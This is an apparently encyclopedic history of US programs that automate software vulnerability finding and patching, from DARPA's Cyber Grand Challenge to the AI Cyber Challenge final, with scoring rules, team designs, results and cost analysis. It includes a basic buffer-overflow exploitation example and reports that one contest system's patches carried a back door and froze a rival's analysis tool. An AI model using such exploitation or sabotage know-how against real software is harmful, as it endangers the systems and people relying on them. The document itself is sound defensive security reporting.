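# US government programs to automate cyber defense, from the Cyber Grand Challenge to the AI Cyber Challenge and after

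## The premise and the Cyber Grand Challenge, 2013–2022

Since 2013 the US government has paid for a series of contests, pilots and coordination programs meant to automate the defense of computer software. The first was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a tournament in which computers attacked and repaired programs with no human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, announced the contest on 22 October 2013 and held the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016.

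The Defense Department runs largely on the same commercial operating systems and applications as private industry, and people keep discovering flaws in them. Defenders have to fix every flaw because an attacker needs only one. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) describes a cycle in which an intrusion occurs, defenders discover it, and they then write a fix, install it, and recover. Trained analysts did this work by hand, often spending weeks or months on a single problem. The Heartbleed flaw was in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before a fix circulated in spring 2014. DARPA (2016) cited estimates that such flaws last ten months on average before someone discovers and patches them.

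The Cyber Grand Challenge and the programs that followed it rest on the premise that having machines find and fix software flaws will help defenders more than attackers. This assumes that machines can find flaws, that they can fix them correctly, and that the fixes will reach running systems before attackers use the flaws. Each of these assumptions needs its own evidence. Finding flaws alone favors neither side, because attackers can run the same search.

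A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it misbehave. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example, a function that asks for a name and stores it in a 20-byte space without checking its length. In the paper's simplified picture, the next four bytes hold the return address, where the processor continues when the function ends. The name "Antonio" fits, but if the user types 24 A's, the last four overwrite the return address, and the program crashes when the processor jumps to a meaningless location. An input that demonstrates a flaw in this way is called a proof of vulnerability. An attacker can do worse by filling the first 20 bytes with instructions and the last four with the address of those instructions, so that the processor runs them. A patch is a change to the program that removes the vulnerability, in this case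 an added check that stops reading before the space is full.

The Cyber Grand Challenge's organizers commissioned entire programs, each with at least one known flaw. The contest did not use zero-days, which are real vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers do not yet know about (maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who accept changes to an open-source project). Nor did it use synthetic vulnerabilities, which contest organizers plant in real software so that they can score their discovery.

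### The contest and its rules

DARPA asked each team for a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities with no human involved. *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, a talk by Davidson, a member of the team that came second, counts 104 teams at the start, 28 in the qualifying event of June 2015 and seven in the final. In the qualifier, each machine had 24 hours to analyze 131 unfamiliar programs, crash them and return repaired versions. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) describes a system that did well at both finding and patching flaws but came ninth, two places short of qualifying. One of the teams that crashed the most programs was eliminated because its patches performed badly, according to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues.

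All the programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built for the purpose. Programs use system calls to get services from an operating system, such as receiving data or reserving memory. DECREE had seven system calls, compared with more than 300 in Linux. The small number mattered because several analysis techniques need a hand-written model of what each call does, and writing 300 models is tedious and involves little research.

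In the final, the machines also attacked each other. Each ran its own copy of every program on a networked host, and could submit patched replacements and launch proofs of vulnerability against its six rivals' copies. To succeed, a proof had to either take control of where the processor went next, which stood in for running an attacker's code, or leak four bytes from a secret area of memory, which stood in for data theft. A crash alone no longer counted. Every machine could also download and study its rivals' patches, so it could use a poor patch to locate the flaw.

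The scoring rule shaped everything that happened. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* gives it as a product, and DARPA's *CGC FAQ* confirms that the game multiplied the result by 100:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

A machine earned this score for each program in each round. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), the organizers' account of the scoring, defines the terms used in the final. Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and was the worse of two measurements: how many functional tests the program still passed, and how much extra time, memory or file size it now used. Overhead of up to 5 percent carried no penalty. Security was 2 if no rival successfully attacked the program that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of rivals the machine had successfully attacked, so it ranged from 1 to 2. When a machine replaced a program, its availability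 for that program was zero that round, a penalty meant to imitate downtime.

The table works through one program in one round, for a machine that is not attacking anyone.

| Situation | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program, no successful attack | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| Original program, a rival succeeds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Round in which the patch goes in | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
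| Sound patch, in later rounds | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| Slow or faulty patch, in later rounds | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 80 |

So a patch that reduced availability enough earned less than leaving the flaw unpatched. Suppose a rival successfully attacks the same program in every round. Unpatched, the program earns 100 points per round. With a perfect patch, it earns nothing in the first round and 200 in each round after that, which puts it ahead by the third round. If the patch lowers availability to 0.6, it takes seven rounds to get ahead, and at 0.5 it never catches up. If no rival has found the flaw, any patch is a net loss. That loss was larger for a machine exploiting all six rivals because the scoring terms were multiplied together, so it gave up 400 points for that program, rather than 200, in the round when it patched its own copy.

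### How Mayhem worked

The winning system, Mayhem, came from ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, had described an earlier version that found exploitable bugs in compiled programs and produced a working exploit for each one it reported. For the contest, the team had to add patching and a strategy for using the patches. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, by the company's chief executive, Brumley (2018), is the fullest technical account.

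Mayhem received compiled programs without their source code, so it first translated the machine instructions into an intermediate form that analysis tools can handle. It then searched for flaws using fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see which ones make it fail. It is fast but gets stuck easily. If the program continues only when four particular bytes arrive, a random guess has about one chance in four billion of matching them. Symbolic execution treats the program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that reach a chosen point in the code. It can work out those four bytes directly, but it is slow. Mayhem ran the two together, and symbolic execution often got past a difficult check so that fuzzing could find the flaw in the code beyond it. Fuzzing uncovered 67 percent of the bugs and symbolic execution 33 percent, though Brumley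 points out that this split records only which technique made the final discovery. When an input caused a crash, Mayhem also searched nearby, because its developers reasoned that bugs cluster.

Mayhem started patching before it had found any flaws. As soon as a program arrived, the system generated regression tests, which record how the original behaves so that later versions can be compared with it. It then prepared hardening patches, which add general safety checks throughout a program whether or not it has a known flaw, and bug-specific patches, which rewrite only the code around a known crash. Mayhem replayed its tests against each patched version, measured what had broken or slowed down, and kept a set of patches to choose from.

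The last step was deciding whether to deploy any of the patches. A patch with 5 percent overhead might be worth holding back unless an attack seemed likely. Alex Rebert, who led the team, explained the reasoning to Vamosi in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a podcast episode that the company produced. If Mayhem found a bug within seconds, other machines would probably find it too, and a patch was worth the overhead. A crash in Mayhem's own copy of a program was another warning sign. The team expected rivals to use similar signals, so it had Mayhem send inputs that crashed the rivals' programs without exploiting them, hoping to provoke needless patches.

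### The final of 4 August 2016

The final ran for 96 rounds over a little more than nine hours, according to *Cyber Grand Challenge*, Lunge Technology's official archive. Mayhem won the $2 million first prize with 270,042 points. Xandra, built by the software company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, came second with 262,036 and received $1 million. Mechanical Phish, built by the Shellphish team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, came third with 254,452 and received $750,000. Communications of the ACM put the program's total budget at $55 million.

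Mayhem won despite breaking down. Partway through the game, its team noticed that it had stopped sending any network traffic and asked DARPA to let them reboot it. The organizers found no fault in their own equipment and refused, since the contest was about autonomy. The team never established the cause. Their best guess was a growing backlog, because the system was submitting work for rounds that had already closed.

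Mayhem could keep its lead after stalling because a machine that did nothing would still have scored well. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) used DARPA's raw data to calculate that an idle machine would have scored about 258,500 points, enough for third place. In the same data, Mayhem's scores are mostly higher than the idle machine's for the first 38 or so rounds and then almost match them to the end, so nearly all of its winning margin came from the early game. The estimate assumes that an attack that worked on one rival would have worked on the idle machine, and it misses attacks that failed only because everyone had already patched. But Shoshitaishvili and colleagues ran their own simulation and got a similar figure, 255,678, also good for third. They also found that Mechanical Phish would have won with 271,506 points if it had patched only the programs it could exploit itself.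 Instead, it patched everything it could, as the team had decided to do a few hours before the start.

Inactivity helped a machine's score because successful attacks were rare. The game used 82 sets of programs, all deliberately flawed, and the seven machines together proved vulnerabilities in 20. Davidson's breakdown ranks Mayhem first in availability but sixth of seven in both defense and attack. By his tally, only Mayhem and Xandra gained points overall from their defensive moves, while the other five each lost between roughly 10,000 and 25,000. Some of these losses came from the fixed penalty for patching programs that nobody was attacking, and some from bad patches. Price and colleagues report that at least two teams badly slowed their own services with flawed replacements.

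The machines also did well against several famous bugs that the organizers had rebuilt inside the contest programs. Zurier (2016) reported in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* that six of the seven machines patched the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a worm that hit 75,000 systems in under ten minutes in 2003, and that six proved it existed. Six also patched Heartbleed, though only one produced a proof. All of this took minutes. One machine proved the existence of a version of a difficult bug in the mail program Sendmail. Researchers had published papers asking why automatic tools could not find that bug. Rivals got past Xandra's defenses only once, on one set of programs in one round.

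Mayhem then played in the human contest at DEF CON, the hacker conference that opened in Las Vegas the same week, and finished last of 15 teams. It scored 72,047 points against the winners' 113,555, although the team directly above it had only 73,368. Mike Walker, the DARPA program manager who had launched the challenge, had said beforehand that any finish other than last would be shocking. Mechanical Phish also took part, informally, as an assistant to Shellphish's human team. It used the humans' interactions with a program as starting points for its own search and produced more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found.

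### What carried over to real software

Walker called the result proof of principle for defense at machine speed, in DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). That is fair for finding flaws, and evidence from outside the contest supports it. Brumley describes a study in which Mayhem examined 37,391 programs from Debian, a widely used version of Linux. It found 13,875 new bugs at an average cost of 28 cents each, and 250 of them gave an attacker a command line on the machine. Cyberdyne, the Trail of Bits system, was later used in commercial code audits, according to Goodman and Dinaburg's *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (2018).

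There is much less evidence for correct automated fixing. The contest programs were small and self-contained, and most had been compiled without the optimizations that make real software harder to disassemble. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues doubted that their patching tool would work satisfactorily on large programs. Real software also seldom comes as a single program with one obvious entry point. To fuzz one part of a library, someone usually has to write a fuzzing harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to that part. The contest programs didn't need one.

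The scoring also rewarded patches that no maintainer would want. Price and colleagues had hoped that the performance penalty would push teams toward repairing the flaw itself. But DARPA had padded each program with a dummy document and a routine that checked it, and teams learned to strip these out to offset the overhead of general hardening. Mechanical Phish's patches were all of this kind. They also carried a back door, in case a rival copied them, and an instruction that froze a common analysis tool. These tactics made sense in the contest, and the automatic tests for function and speed could not penalize them.

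The Cyber Grand Challenge did not test whether fixes arrive in time, although DARPA's 2014 rules had listed installing the patch as a separate step in the defensive cycle. In the final, a patch took effect after one round, about five minutes, without a vendor having to approve it or a customer having to install it. The successor contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, moved to real open-source software in 2023.

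Between the two challenges, the government mostly bought the ability to find vulnerabilities rather than fix them. In June 2017 DARPA's acting director, Steven Walker, told a defense conference that closing a vulnerability could still take as long as 300 days. Pomerleau (2017), in *3 ways DARPA will attack the cyber problem*, reported that the next step was to turn the experiment into an operational capability. Mayhem is the clearest case. In 2020 ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* announced a contract that was open to any defense or intelligence organization and capped their spending at $45 million. The Air Force, Navy and Army were all using the tool, according to SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon*, a summary of press coverage from that year. Mayhem took minutes to find a flaw in the control software of a passenger aircraft,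 and the manufacturer then confirmed and fixed it.

The product the military bought did less than the machine that had won in Las Vegas. ForAllSecure's early users had told it to concentrate on finding vulnerabilities, and it withheld autonomous patching. The company cited lawyers' concern that a customer whose tool rewrote a vendor's program might breach the license or lose the right to support.

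## Language models and the start of the AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2024

The machines in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge worked on compiled programs and mostly repaired them by adding general safety checks. A programmer fixing the same flaw would read the source code, work out what the faulty function was supposed to do, and change a few lines. By 2023, large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text, including source code, to predict what comes next, could do part of that job. They could explain a function, point out a likely mistake and write a replacement.

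Models could also help with fuzzing. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random almost never produces a valid PDF file or spreadsheet, so most of its inputs fail the first format check and never reach the code behind it. A model can read the checking code, infer the format and write an input that passes. Team Atlanta, which went on to win the AI Cyber Challenge, realized while designing its system that more computing power alone would not find the hard flaws in Java programs. The team's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* explains that those flaws needed structured, meaningful inputs that random changes could not produce.

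Handing a model an entire program did not work. Theori, a security company that reached the final, calculated in *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024) that feeding the Linux kernel once to the cheapest model available in the contest would have cost about $130, more than the $100 budget for a whole project. The kernel was also too big for any model to take in at once, and models tend to do worse as their input approaches the limit. Showing a model one change at a time failed too, because whether it is safe to remove a length check, for example, can depend on code elsewhere. Designers had to choose which code to show a model and then check its conclusions by running the program.

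### Executive Order 14110 and its pilots

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The order covered both the dangers of AI for computer security and its uses in defense. Developers of the most powerful models had to give the Commerce Department the results of any tests of their models' ability to discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits. The department also had to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had to assess every year how AI might make that infrastructure easier to attack, and the Treasury had to publish advice for financial institutions on AI-specific security risks.

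Section 4.3(b) required the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security each to complete a pilot within 180 days using AI, "such as large-language models," to help find and fix vulnerabilities in critical government software, systems and networks. Defense was responsible for national security systems and Homeland Security for the rest. Within 270 days, each had to report to the president's national security adviser on any vulnerabilities it had found and fixed and on what it had learned. The section did not require either department to publish its report.

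The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which guides the defense of civilian government networks, ran the Homeland Security pilot. CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection* is a short public account of it. From late 2023 to early 2024, the agency examined whether detection products that used AI were more effective than those that did not. It focused on newer products, such as those built on language models, and considered only those available by 31 December 2023. It tested them in security assessments of federal partners' networks and in a controlled environment.

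CISA's report was ready for the White House on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order. The agency concluded that AI was best used to supplement existing detection tools, not to replace them. Analysts sometimes needed a lot of time to learn the new features, and the improvement could be negligible. Some tools also behaved unpredictably and were hard to troubleshoot.

CISA's fact sheet does not name products or give detection rates, so readers cannot tell how large any gains were. The order covered both finding and fixing vulnerabilities, but CISA compared tools only on finding them. The comparison is best read as a record of commercial tools from 2023, because the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge final ran mostly on models released after the pilot.

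For its own pilot, the Defense Department chose an Army tool, according to DefenseScoop's *Panoptic Junction*, which takes its title from the tool's name.

### A contest on real code

DARPA had launched the AI Cyber Challenge on 9 August 2023, nearly three months before the order. DARPA (2023) described a two-year contest to produce systems that automatically find and fix flaws in the open-source software on which infrastructure depends. Volunteers develop much of this software, and the Linux Foundation estimated that it was part of roughly 80 percent of modern software stacks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to provide technology and expertise. The Open Source Security Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, served as adviser.

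The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America’s Critical Software* (2023) promised almost $20 million in prizes and $7 million to help small businesses compete. Seven small businesses, including Trail of Bits, received $1 million each in March 2024 (Trail of Bits, 2024). Other teams could enter without this funding. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), DARPA's counterpart for medical research, later joined as a partner, and the total award money grew to $29.5 million. For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits, or $50,000 per finalist, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

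In the AI Cyber Challenge, each cyber reasoning system worked separately instead of attacking the others, as systems had in the Cyber Grand Challenge. The organizers planted synthetic vulnerabilities in real programs written in C or Java and gave each system the source code. Systems earned points for proofs of vulnerability and for patches. To accept a prize, a team had to agree to release its system as open-source software after the final so that maintainers could use it.

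### The 2024 semifinal

The semifinal took place at DEF CON in August 2024. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of competing teams at 42, while DARPA (2024) reported testing nearly 40 systems. All the systems worked on the same five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, and two Java programs, Jenkins and Apache Tika. According to Theori's account, each system had four hours per project, three moderately powerful computers and $100 in model credits. Only flaws in changes made to the original project counted. To get credit for a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it, identify the change that introduced it, and name the type of error it caused. A patch had to compile and pass both public and hidden tests.

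The systems together found 22 of the 59 planted vulnerabilities (37 percent) and patched 15 (25 percent), according to program manager Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. A vulnerability counts as found if any one system found it. DARPA's 2025 announcement describes the 25 percent as a share of the vulnerabilities identified, but the slides show that it is a share of all 59. The systems patched 68 percent of the 22 they found, and a patch took two hours on average.

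Eleven of the 15 patches were for C code and four for Java. The systems found flaws in all five projects and patched at least one flaw in each of four projects. Wheeler (2024), in *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*, noted that the systems struggled with the Linux kernel, which is huge compared with most projects. Wheeler, who was advising the contest for the Open Source Security Foundation, thought that fixing even some problems automatically would be "a big win," especially if false reports were rare.

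Team Atlanta's system also found a zero-day in SQLite3. The report went through the project's usual process, with people handling the last steps, and Wheeler wrote within days of the semifinal that the main version of the code already contained a fix. This is the only semifinal result that gives evidence on whether fixes reach real software.

Seven teams advanced and won $2 million each, although DARPA had planned for at most five. Theori, which entered late and assigned two employees to the project, says its system came first.

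The semifinal rules allowed a team to patch only flaws that it had proved itself by submitting an input that triggered them. The organizers could then test each patch by running that input again to see whether the program still failed. But a team could never patch more flaws than it found, so a system that was good at repair and poor at discovery had little to fix. Zhang and colleagues report that the organizers dropped the rule for this reason. In the final, the organizers tested each patch against every team's proofs, so a system could earn points for fixing a flaw that only a rival had triggered.

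Preparing each semifinal project had taken a lot of engineering, so the organizers built the final's challenges using OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects. It came with build instructions and ready-made fuzzing harnesses.

### How the finalists' systems find flaws

Zhang and colleagues examined the code of all seven finalists. Several of the researchers had competed, including Zhang, who was on Team Atlanta. The paper describes two ways of producing a proof of vulnerability, and five of the seven teams used both.

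The first was fuzzing with help from language models. A fuzzer begins with sample inputs, called seeds, and keeps the variations that reach new parts of the code. Five teams collected seeds from public databases before the contest. During the contest, a model read a harness, inferred what kind of input it accepted, and wrote more seeds. When the fuzzer stopped reaching new code, the system could show a model the unreached code and ask for an input that would reach it. Every team that did this had the model write a short Python program to generate the input, rather than the input itself. Shellphish, the team behind Mechanical Phish in 2016, had a component called Grammar Guy that wrote a description of the input format and refined it as the fuzzer reported its progress, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025).

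In the second method, a model picked out suspicious code and then wrote an input to trigger the suspected flaw. Theori took this method furthest. Its system collected possible bugs from language models and from Infer, a conventional tool that examines code without running it (Theori, 2025). Infer reports any operation it cannot prove safe, and about 99.9 percent of its reports were false alarms by Theori's criteria.

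The system therefore had to filter the reports, which it did in two stages. A model first judged whether each report was "likely" or "unlikely" to be real, and the system converted the probabilities behind that answer into a score from 0 to 1. This cost about a tenth of a cent per report. At most the top 20 percent then went to an agent, a language model that works in a loop and can use tools, in this case to look through the source code. The agent cost about 50 cents per report. For 10,000 reports, scoring them all and sending the top fifth to the agent would cost about $1,010, compared with $5,000 for sending every report to the agent.

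Another agent then tried to trigger the surviving candidates. It began with a function that turned meaningful values, such as a username and a password, into the exact bytes the harness took as input. The system tested this function separately and saved it, so later attempts could focus on the flaw. Three models worked on each candidate at the same time, and when one produced an input that crashed the program, the system stopped the other two.

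The systems also shared results between the language models and the fuzzer. A model's failed attempt to trigger a flaw often came close, so the systems passed it to the fuzzer as a seed. Theori sometimes saw the fuzzer crash the program with such a seed before the model did. The systems gave the models data on which code the fuzzer had reached, and some teams included inputs that reached suspicious code without causing a failure.

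To see how much the models contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on the final's planted vulnerabilities, in three runs of up to six hours. The fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists' systems found 22 that it missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Reaching some of these required input in formats such as PDF files and spreadsheets, and reaching others required compressed or encoded data. Since nearly all the systems included the same kind of fuzzing, Zhang and colleagues credit most of the difference to language models. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that gave the systems a recent code change to inspect, which narrowed the search considerably. Every system failed on two planted flaws that involved cryptographic calculations, because the models kept getting the arithmetic wrong.

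### From a proof to a patch

All seven systems repaired flaws in roughly the same way. Each system first looked for the root cause, which may be far from where the program crashed, and four teams had separate components for this. A model then wrote a change to the source code. The system compiled the result, reran the input that had triggered the flaw and, in all but one case, ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, the system usually sent the error back to the model for another try.

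A patch can pass these checks and still be wrong. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), which describes Team Atlanta's patching system, calls a patch that passes them "plausible". For example, deleting the function from 2016 that read a name without checking its length would stop the crash, and the patch would pass if the project had no test that entered a name. For this reason, the organizers reviewed patches by hand in the final. Two teams also fuzzed the patched program briefly to see if it would still fail, and others asked a model whether the change dealt with the real cause.

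Before submitting, a system also had to identify which crashes came from the same flaw, because duplicate patches carried a penalty. Team Atlanta's system used its patches to find duplicates. If an existing patch stopped a new crash, the system treated the crash as a duplicate. If a new patch also stopped all the crashes that an older patch had fixed, the system merged the two.

### Three designs

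Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, ran many methods in parallel. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025) describes separate bug-finding systems for C and Java, plus one that handled both. The C system ran three established fuzzers together because each did well on different programs. According to incomplete logs from the final, the combined system produced 84 of the 118 proofs that passed automatic verification. The specialized Java system was still useful, producing 15 of the 23 proofs for Java.

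The team also had eight patching agents. During development, it noticed that some were fast but tended to remove functions or make them exit early, so it ran the more careful ones first. It also ran agents in parallel on different companies' models, so that one company's usage limits would not stop all the work.

Trail of Bits built its system, Buttercup, around a fixed workflow of small, well-defined steps, and used language models only where conventional tools were inadequate. Separate agents found the root cause, gathered the relevant code, wrote the patch and analyzed failed attempts. The team avoided the most powerful reasoning models because it believed cheaper ones were good enough once it had broken the problem down properly.

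Theori gave its models much more freedom and kept fuzzing as a backup, partly because a system built this way would improve whenever the models did. Its agents began trying to trigger a flaw and writing a patch for it at the same time. If the system later found an input that triggered the flaw, it tested the patch on that input and started again if the patch failed. The new rules let Theori submit a patch even without such an input, but its system first waited at least 45 minutes and took into account how well its proven patches had been doing. Trail of Bits, based on interviews with its rivals, put Theori's limit at two unproven patches for each proven one. Team Atlanta had also built a way to patch without proof, but turned it off before the final to avoid the penalty for wrong patches.

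## The 2025 final and what became of its systems

DARPA scheduled the scored round of the final for 26 June 2025, after three unscored rehearsals. The round lasted about 143 hours. The seven finalists' systems worked without human help on 53 challenge projects, 48 of which counted toward the score. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. In the semifinal, the language model budget had been $100 per project.

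The 48 scored projects came from 24 open-source code bases and contained 63 planted vulnerabilities, according to Zhang and colleagues. In 16 projects, a system had to search the whole program. In the other 32, it received a recent change to the code and had to find any flaws the change introduced or exposed. Some projects contained no planted flaw, so any flaw a system proved there was a zero-day.

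### How the scoring worked

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) describes four kinds of submission. The organizers weighted each by the time it would save a developer, or waste if it was wrong.

| Submission | What the system had to do | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | Supply an input that reliably crashes the program | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | Remove the flaw without breaking the program | 3 to 6 |
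| Report check | Judge whether an analysis tool's bug report is right | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | Say which proof, patch and report concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The first three were worth full points at the start of a challenge and half at the deadline. A correct bundle of a proof and a patch added half their combined value, plus 3 points if it also matched them to a report. An incorrect bundle lost points. The organizers then multiplied a team's total for each challenge by an accuracy factor, in which *r* is the share of its submissions that were right:

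accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

The penalty is small until accuracy gets poor. A team that is right 90 percent of the time loses almost nothing, one that is right half the time loses 6 percent, and one that is right a quarter of the time loses 32 percent.

Suppose a challenge contains one flaw. A system proves the flaw exists with three-quarters of the time left, submits a patch with half the time left, and bundles the proof with the patch. The table compares a patch that works with one that doesn't fix the flaw.

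| | Patch works | Patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Patch | 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 | 0 |
| Bundle | 0.5 × (1.75 + 4.5) = 3.125 | −0.5 × 1.75 = −0.875 |
| Accuracy factor | 1 (three of three right) | 0.80 (one of three right) |
| Total | 9.375 | 0.70 |

The proof alone would have earned 1.75 points, so a bad patch could be worse than none, as in 2016. To score, a patch had to pass the project's functional tests and stop every proof of the flaw produced by any team or the organizers. The rules also barred patches that merely hid a flaw. For example, if a program released the same piece of memory twice, a system could not fix it by deleting every instruction that released memory. Unlike in 2016, a patch lost no points for slowing the program down.

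### The results and the competing counts

DARPA announced the winners at DEF CON on 8 August 2025. The scores, spending and patch figures below come from Zhang and colleagues; the numbers of correct patches are calculated from their percentages.

| Team | Score | Prize | Correct patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $4 million | 31 of 37 (84%) | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $3 million | 19 of 24 (79%) | $39,600 |
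| Theori | 210.7 | $1.5 million | 20 of 63 (32%) | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | none | 14 of 60 (23%) | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | none | 11 of 11 (100%) | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | none | 3 of 4 (75%) | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | none | 1 of 3 (33%) | $7,800 |

Together the systems found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. Carney's slides from the award ceremony list 70 planted vulnerabilities, of which 77 percent were found and 61 percent patched. The organizers later corrected the total to 63, which raised the shares to 86 and 68 percent. The 68 percent is a share of all planted vulnerabilities, but DARPA labels it a share of those found, a mistake it also makes with the semifinal's 25 percent. The systems patched 80 percent of the vulnerabilities they found in the final, compared with 68 percent in the semifinal.

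Sources also differ on the number of zero-days. DARPA first reported 18, six in C and 12 in Java. The systems had patched 11 of them, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with 12 patched. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives a third figure of 27 issues, which the security firm Ada Logics reproduced before anyone contacted the maintainers. Woeste was a staff member of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which managed the reporting of these bugs.

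Some of the 27 were not security problems by the projects' standards. The Apache POI project, which maintains a Java library for Microsoft Office files, warns users to expect any kind of error when the library processes a document, so an input that only caused an error did not count as a security problem. Maintainers had already fixed some of the others, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found one.

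The share of flaws found rose from 37 to 86 percent, and the share patched rose from 25 to 68 percent. DARPA presented this as evidence of how far the technology had come in a year. Better models and systems surely account for some of the rise, but the final also had different target programs and far larger budgets, and teams could now get credit for patching a flaw without proving it existed.

Many of the final's flaws were also easy to find. Three projects, Wireshark, shadowsocks and systemd, contained 21 of the 63, and the organizers' notes show that they meant these mainly to test patching and the recognition of duplicates. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63, including 32 of the 54 that the finalists discovered.

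### The $152 figure

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task and noted that bug bounties, which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. Carney's slides define the figure as the cost of one success, meaning a correct proof, patch, report check or bundle. DARPA doesn't explain the calculation in either place, and its other totals don't show how it was done. Dividing the teams' total spending of $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, while dividing the $82,000 they spent on models gives about 540.

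The submission data in Zhang and colleagues' paper imply roughly 430 successes, which would be about $835 each in total spending, or $190 in model spending alone. A total near 2,360 would probably have to include repeated proofs of the same flaw. Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single vulnerability.

Even a reliable cost per success would be hard to compare with a bounty, because one flaw could count as several successes. Dividing total spending by the 43 planted vulnerabilities patched gives about $8,300 each. This overstates the cost for a single system, because seven teams were working on the same flaws. Theori spent about $1,600 per correct patch and Team Atlanta about $3,300.

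A bounty is also paid only for a flaw in real software that the owner agrees is worth the money, and the researcher bears the cost of searches that find nothing. The $152 covers computing and models at most, not the two years of development, the organizers' work in preparing the targets, or the work of checking the results and reporting them to maintainers. However, a bounty usually buys only a report, while the systems also produced patches.

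### Reliability and the rankings

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80 percent higher than Trail of Bits. In a study released in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to whether their systems kept running. The researchers include members of Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, a company that organized the contest. Those ties gave them access to the official database and all seven code bases, but also make it harder to treat the study as an outside evaluation, though this conclusion is not especially favorable to the winning team's techniques.

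Team Atlanta's system scored in all seven phases of the final. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori kept pace early on, then nearly stopped scoring after the third and fourth phases. The most likely cause was Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, whose 47 fuzzing harnesses took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. That was enough to crash a system that did not manage its storage carefully. The researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis because the teams chose which records to send the organizers.

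Other teams lost points to ordinary software faults. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for finding vulnerabilities, but a bug in how it submitted patches cost it most of its patching points. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Shellphish set its model budget incorrectly and spent only $2,900 of its $50,000. Even Team Atlanta's winning system failed silently on every challenge based on Apache POI. Team Atlanta wrote in *AIxCC Final and Team Atlanta* that its members felt more relief than excitement at winning, because the contest had demanded such reliable engineering.

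Trail of Bits beat Theori to second place on accuracy. Before penalties, Theori led by about seven points, but its 16.3-point accuracy penalty put it nearly nine points behind, a difference worth $1.5 million in prize money.

To separate technique from reliability, Zhang and colleagues estimated what a simple system using ordinary fuzzing and ready-made patching agents could have scored. They concluded that it would have finished in the top three if it had run without breaking down. The finalists also missed some flaws that ordinary fuzzing found, mostly for mundane reasons. For example, one bug in systemd crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once discarded valid proofs of the bug.

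### How many patches were right

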